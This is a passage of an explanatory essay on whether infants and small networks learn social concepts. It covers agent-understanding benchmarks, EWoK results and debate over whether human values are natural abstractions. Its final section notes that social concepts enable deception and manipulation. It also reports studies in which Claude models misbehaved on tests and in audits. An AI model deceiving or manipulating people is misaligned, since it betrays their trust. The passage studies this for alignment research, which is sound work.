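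Rare words are still a problem for a learner that depends on the words themselves. Frank estimates that a child hears 100,000 to a million words a month. A word that occurs once in every 100,000 would therefore come up one to ten times a month, and hearing it ten to a hundred times would take between one month and about eight years.

A child also has evidence that a camera doesn't record. She feels a bite, notices that she is in trouble, and learns that asking works better than grabbing. Toddlers also hear about sharing and hurting when they fight with other children over toys. None of the three SAYCam children had a sibling when they were recorded, so their recordings probably contain few such fights.

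### Infants and networks watch the same cartoons

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to give infants and networks the same test of how they understand agents. Its videos show an overhead view of simple shapes moving around a grid. In each episode, the observer watches eight short videos of an agent behaving consistently, such as always going to the same one of two objects. A ninth video has either an expected or an unexpected ending. As in the IntPhys tests of physics, a network passes if the unexpected ending surprises it more than the expected one, and guessing scores 50%. Surprise here means the network's largest prediction error during the video.

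*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-olds over Zoom, first 26 infants on two tasks and then 58 others on up to six. In both experiments, the infants looked longer when an agent switched from its usual object to a new one, and when an agent that had taken efficient paths took a needless detour. The result for objects only just reached statistical significance each time. On the other four tasks, the infants showed no clear expectation.

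The networks were first trained on thousands of simpler cartoons in the same style. Their predictions favored efficient paths even more strongly than the infants' expectations did, but they did not predict that an agent would keep preferring the same object. One network predicted that the agent would return to the same place. The other two usually predicted that it would go to whichever object was closer, although their training had included agents that consistently chose one object.

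Stojnić and colleagues also measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' across all six tasks. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, whereas an imaginary observer that was never surprised would be only 0.143 away. This comparison exaggerates the networks' failure. Infants' looking times vary a lot, so their average preferences were small, and the measure penalises a network for having a strong expectation, even a correct one.

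Later models did better, and Li and colleagues compare several of them. The recurrent network in this table, one of the original three models, reads a video in order and predicts the next frame. The first transformer also predicts frames, and the second predicts both frames and the agent's position.

| What the observer should expect | Recurrent network | Transformer | Transformer with positions | Bayesian model |
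|---|---|---|---|---|
| An efficient agent takes a short path | 99.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| An agent chooses the same object as before | 47.6% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 99.7% |
| A new agent may not share that preference | 50.3% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 99.2% |
| Only an agent that was efficient before avoids detours | 50.1% | 80.4% | 29.5% | 96.6% |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 62.5% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 99.7% |

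The first transformer's result of 21.4% shows that a network can predict events well in training without learning what causes them. During training, a barrier disappeared once the agent put a key in a lock. In the test, the key was farther away, and the network predicted that the barrier would disappear before the agent reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it had learned roughly how long barriers last rather than what removes them.

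The Bayesian model comes from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Nishad Gothoskar and colleagues. Models of this kind assume that agents have goals and pursue them fairly efficiently, and then work backwards from movement to goal:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{path})\propto P(\text{path}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to want a ball or a cone. If it steps left 90% of the time when it wants the ball and 20% when it wants the cone, a single step left raises the probability that it wants the ball from 50% to 82%. Repeating this update over eight videos gives a confident estimate of what the agent prefers.

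This model nearly solves the benchmark, but its designers gave it the concepts of agent, goal and preference, and the positions of the shapes. Its success shows that these assumptions are enough for the test, but not that a learner would develop them. The model also isn't especially infant-like, because the 11-month-olds had clear expectations in only two of the six tasks. The benchmark's correct answers come from earlier studies, some of which used older infants and more familiar objects.

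None of the networks in the table learned from children's recordings, so their results don't show whether a child's experience is enough to learn about goals. Li and colleagues suggest using their tests on models trained on headcam video. Such a model would have the added difficulty of recognising a pentagon as an agent after seeing only people and pets.

### Predicting where someone will look

Li and colleagues also created eight new tasks about belief, helping and social groups. In the false-belief task, an agent repeatedly finds an object in the same one of two rooms. While that agent is away, a second agent moves the object to the other room. The first agent should then look in the old room. In the true-belief task, the first agent watches the move and should go to the new room.

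Their transformer, trained on the cartoons from both benchmarks, predicted the agent's action correctly 97.5% of the time when the agent's belief was true and 2.4% of the time when it was false. It almost always expected the agent to go where the object really was, so its average over the two tasks was 50%, the same as guessing. Three-year-olds make the same mistake in the story version. The true-belief score alone would have been misleading, because an observer can predict what a well-informed agent will do without representing beliefs.

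The result has another possible explanation. Li and colleagues point out that the network may not have understood that a wall blocks the agent's view, in which case its prediction would be reasonable. Infants might not understand this either. In the earlier benchmark, they seemed to treat obstacles as blocking movement but not sight, and nobody has yet reported how infants do on the new videos.

The network correctly predicted 60.7% of the time that an agent would approach another that had helped it, and 58.3% of the time that it would avoid one that had hindered it. Its predicted images suggest that it sometimes predicted the right agent to approach but the wrong route. It scored 38.6% on predicting whether an agent copies the movements of one it has joined. The difficulty of generating the next frame may explain some of these low scores, but they give little sign that the network had learned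 about social relations.

### Small language models on social knowledge

Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK) tests similar concepts in language models. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, wrote about 4,400 items in 11 areas, four of which concern people and how they treat each other. Each item has two contexts and two targets. For example, the contexts might be "Ali is being polite towards Chao" and "Ali is being rude towards Chao", and the targets "Ali is respecting Chao" and "Ali is insulting Chao". With contexts *C*₁ and *C*₂ and matching targets *T*₁ and *T*₂, a model gets full marks if

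$$P(T_1\mid C_1)>P(T_1\mid C_2)\quad\text{and}\quad P(T_2\mid C_2)>P(T_2\mid C_1)$$

A model gets half marks if only one of these is true, so guessing scores 50%. Because each target is right in one context and wrong in the other, a model can't succeed just by preferring common sentences.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used EWoK to test language models trained on BabyView transcripts from 20 English-speaking families. They kept only test items whose words all occurred in the transcripts. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports scores for a French model on a translated version. The table also includes the best entry in the 2024 BabyLM challenge, from *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, and the results of Ivanova and colleagues. The tests differ slightly, so only large gaps between scores are meaningful.

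| Learner | Training text | EWoK score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one BabyView family | 0.7 million tokens | 50.1% |
| GPT-2, all 20 families | 2.8 million tokens | 50.1% |
| French model | 100 million words | 49.9–51.0% |
| Best BabyLM entry of 2024 | up to 100 million words | 58.4% |
| Best of 20 larger open models, 2024 | internet-scale | 80% |
| People | | 95% |

The BabyView model trained on all the families had learned some grammar, scoring 67% on a test where guessing gives 50%. But training on four times as much text made no difference to EWoK scores. The French team tried adding selected Wikipedia articles, dictionary definitions, and relevant passages in the prompt, and the score stayed at chance each time.

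Even the small successes need checking. Many BabyLM teams at first reported scores of 60% to 70% for models that fill in hidden words. Much of those scores came from ties, where a model gave both options the same probability. When the scoring program broke ties at random, most of the scores fell to between 50% and 60%.

Small models could do well on social interactions, such as helping and being polite, without it showing in their overall scores, because these make up only 165 of the 4,400 items. A model that scored 86% on these and 50% on everything else would average about 51.4%, which is within the range the French team expected from guessing (47.9% to 52.1%). Such a result would be slightly easier to detect in the BabyView models, whose scores varied by less than half a point between training runs, although removing items with unfamiliar words may have changed the proportion of social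 items. Published scores for each area would show whether the models do better on social interactions.

The failure also extends beyond social concepts. The BabyView models scored around 50.5% on a different test of whether things inherit the properties of their category. They seem to have trouble using one sentence to judge another, whatever the sentences are about.

Feng and colleagues suggest that conversation at home may contain too little about the wider world. When they trained models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults, all written by GPT-4, EWoK scores did rise steadily with the amount of text. This shows that a small network can learn some knowledge of the world from simple dialogue. But the conversations contain knowledge that GPT-4 had learned from the internet, and real families may not supply it.

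Of the areas EWoK covers, large models score highest on social interactions. The 20 models that Ivanova and colleagues tested averaged 86% on them, and the best scored 95%, against 100% for people. The models did worst on spatial relations, averaging 62%. One would expect the reverse from a system that learned from a camera, which shows left and right directly but not social concepts such as respect. People write a great deal about how others behave but rarely about where objects are.

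Some of this success may come from word association, since "polite" and "respecting" occur in similar texts. Ivanova and colleagues found that a simple method that ignores word order predicted which items were easy for large models, but not which were easy for people. Still, large models' scores suggest that many social concepts can be learned from enough text.

None of these benchmarks tests moral concepts directly. EWoK includes trust and respect but has no area for permission, fairness or moral rules, and the cartoons test helping but not whether helping is right. A chance score on EWoK therefore shows little about whether a small model could, for example, distinguish a broken rule from an accident.

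### Whether human values are natural

Researchers who hope that natural abstractions will help with alignment need to distinguish three claims about a model. It might represent the things people care about, such as people, homes and pain. It might represent human values themselves, including which outcomes are better and how to weigh them against each other. Or it might act on those values. A model could do the first two without the third, just as a historian can understand what mattered to a medieval monk, and even predict what he would have thought right, without living as he did.

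Wentworth once gave a probability of about 70% that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and later raised it to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures.

The mathematics of natural latents helps to explain this doubt. A natural latent must be recoverable from either of two parts of the world alone. If the parts are two societies, someone studying either one could learn that people avoid pain, look after their children and have rules about property, but could not work out the other society's inheritance law. Detailed values might still be natural latents within one culture, where someone could learn much the same rules from any village.

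Those who doubt that values are natural can also argue that history might easily have produced different ones. A partial reply is that people often need shared concepts in order to disagree. Two people can argue about how much liberty to give up for safety only if both know what liberty is. This supports the claim about things people care about, but it doesn't help an AI decide how much liberty to give up, because two systems with identical concepts of liberty and safety could still recommend opposite laws.

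Even *person* may be a less straightforward concept than it looks. Critics point out that if a natural abstraction contains only information that matters far away, it might cover how people look and behave but not what goes on inside them. An AI that valued people in this sense might accept convincing imitations that feel nothing. Wentworth replies that inner structure can be natural too. A tree species' DNA is hidden inside each tree, but all the trees share it, so distant parts of the world have that information in common. The same could be true of whatever goes on in human minds. But this reply works only if the learner has some evidence about that inner structure. In a child's recordings, everything that talks and smiles like a person is a person, apart from a few toys and screens, so the recordings provide little evidence for choosing between a concept that includes inner structure and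 one that covers only appearance and behavior.

The concept of a *goal* raises a different problem. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists find it useful to describe this as pursuing a goal, and people talk about markets and neural networks the same way. The use of the same description for such different systems suggests that *goal* is a natural concept. But Wentworth says nobody knows how to work out a system's goals from its detailed workings. Until someone does, researchers can't reliably check whether a network's concept of a goal matches ours, or what its own goals are.

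### Knowing what is harmful and avoiding harm

Good concepts can make some kinds of bad behaviour easier. Deceiving someone, for example, requires a fairly accurate idea of what they believe and how to change it. A network that always predicts that people will look where the toy really is would be bad at deception. Better social concepts help a system manipulate people as well as follow their wishes.

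Large models already have most of these concepts, so we can use them to study the gap between having a concept and acting on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved. Training a model directly on situations like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. If knowing what honesty and harm are were enough for good conduct, a few corrected examples should have improved the model's behaviour more generally.

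Other kinds of training carried over better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A model that already understands harm may be able to apply such explanations to many new situations, which would be a benefit of having human-like concepts. The experiments don't establish this, because they didn't compare models with and without those concepts.

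Newer models still have this problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These models learned from far more text about right and wrong than any child will hear, so a shortage of moral concepts is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor generalization.
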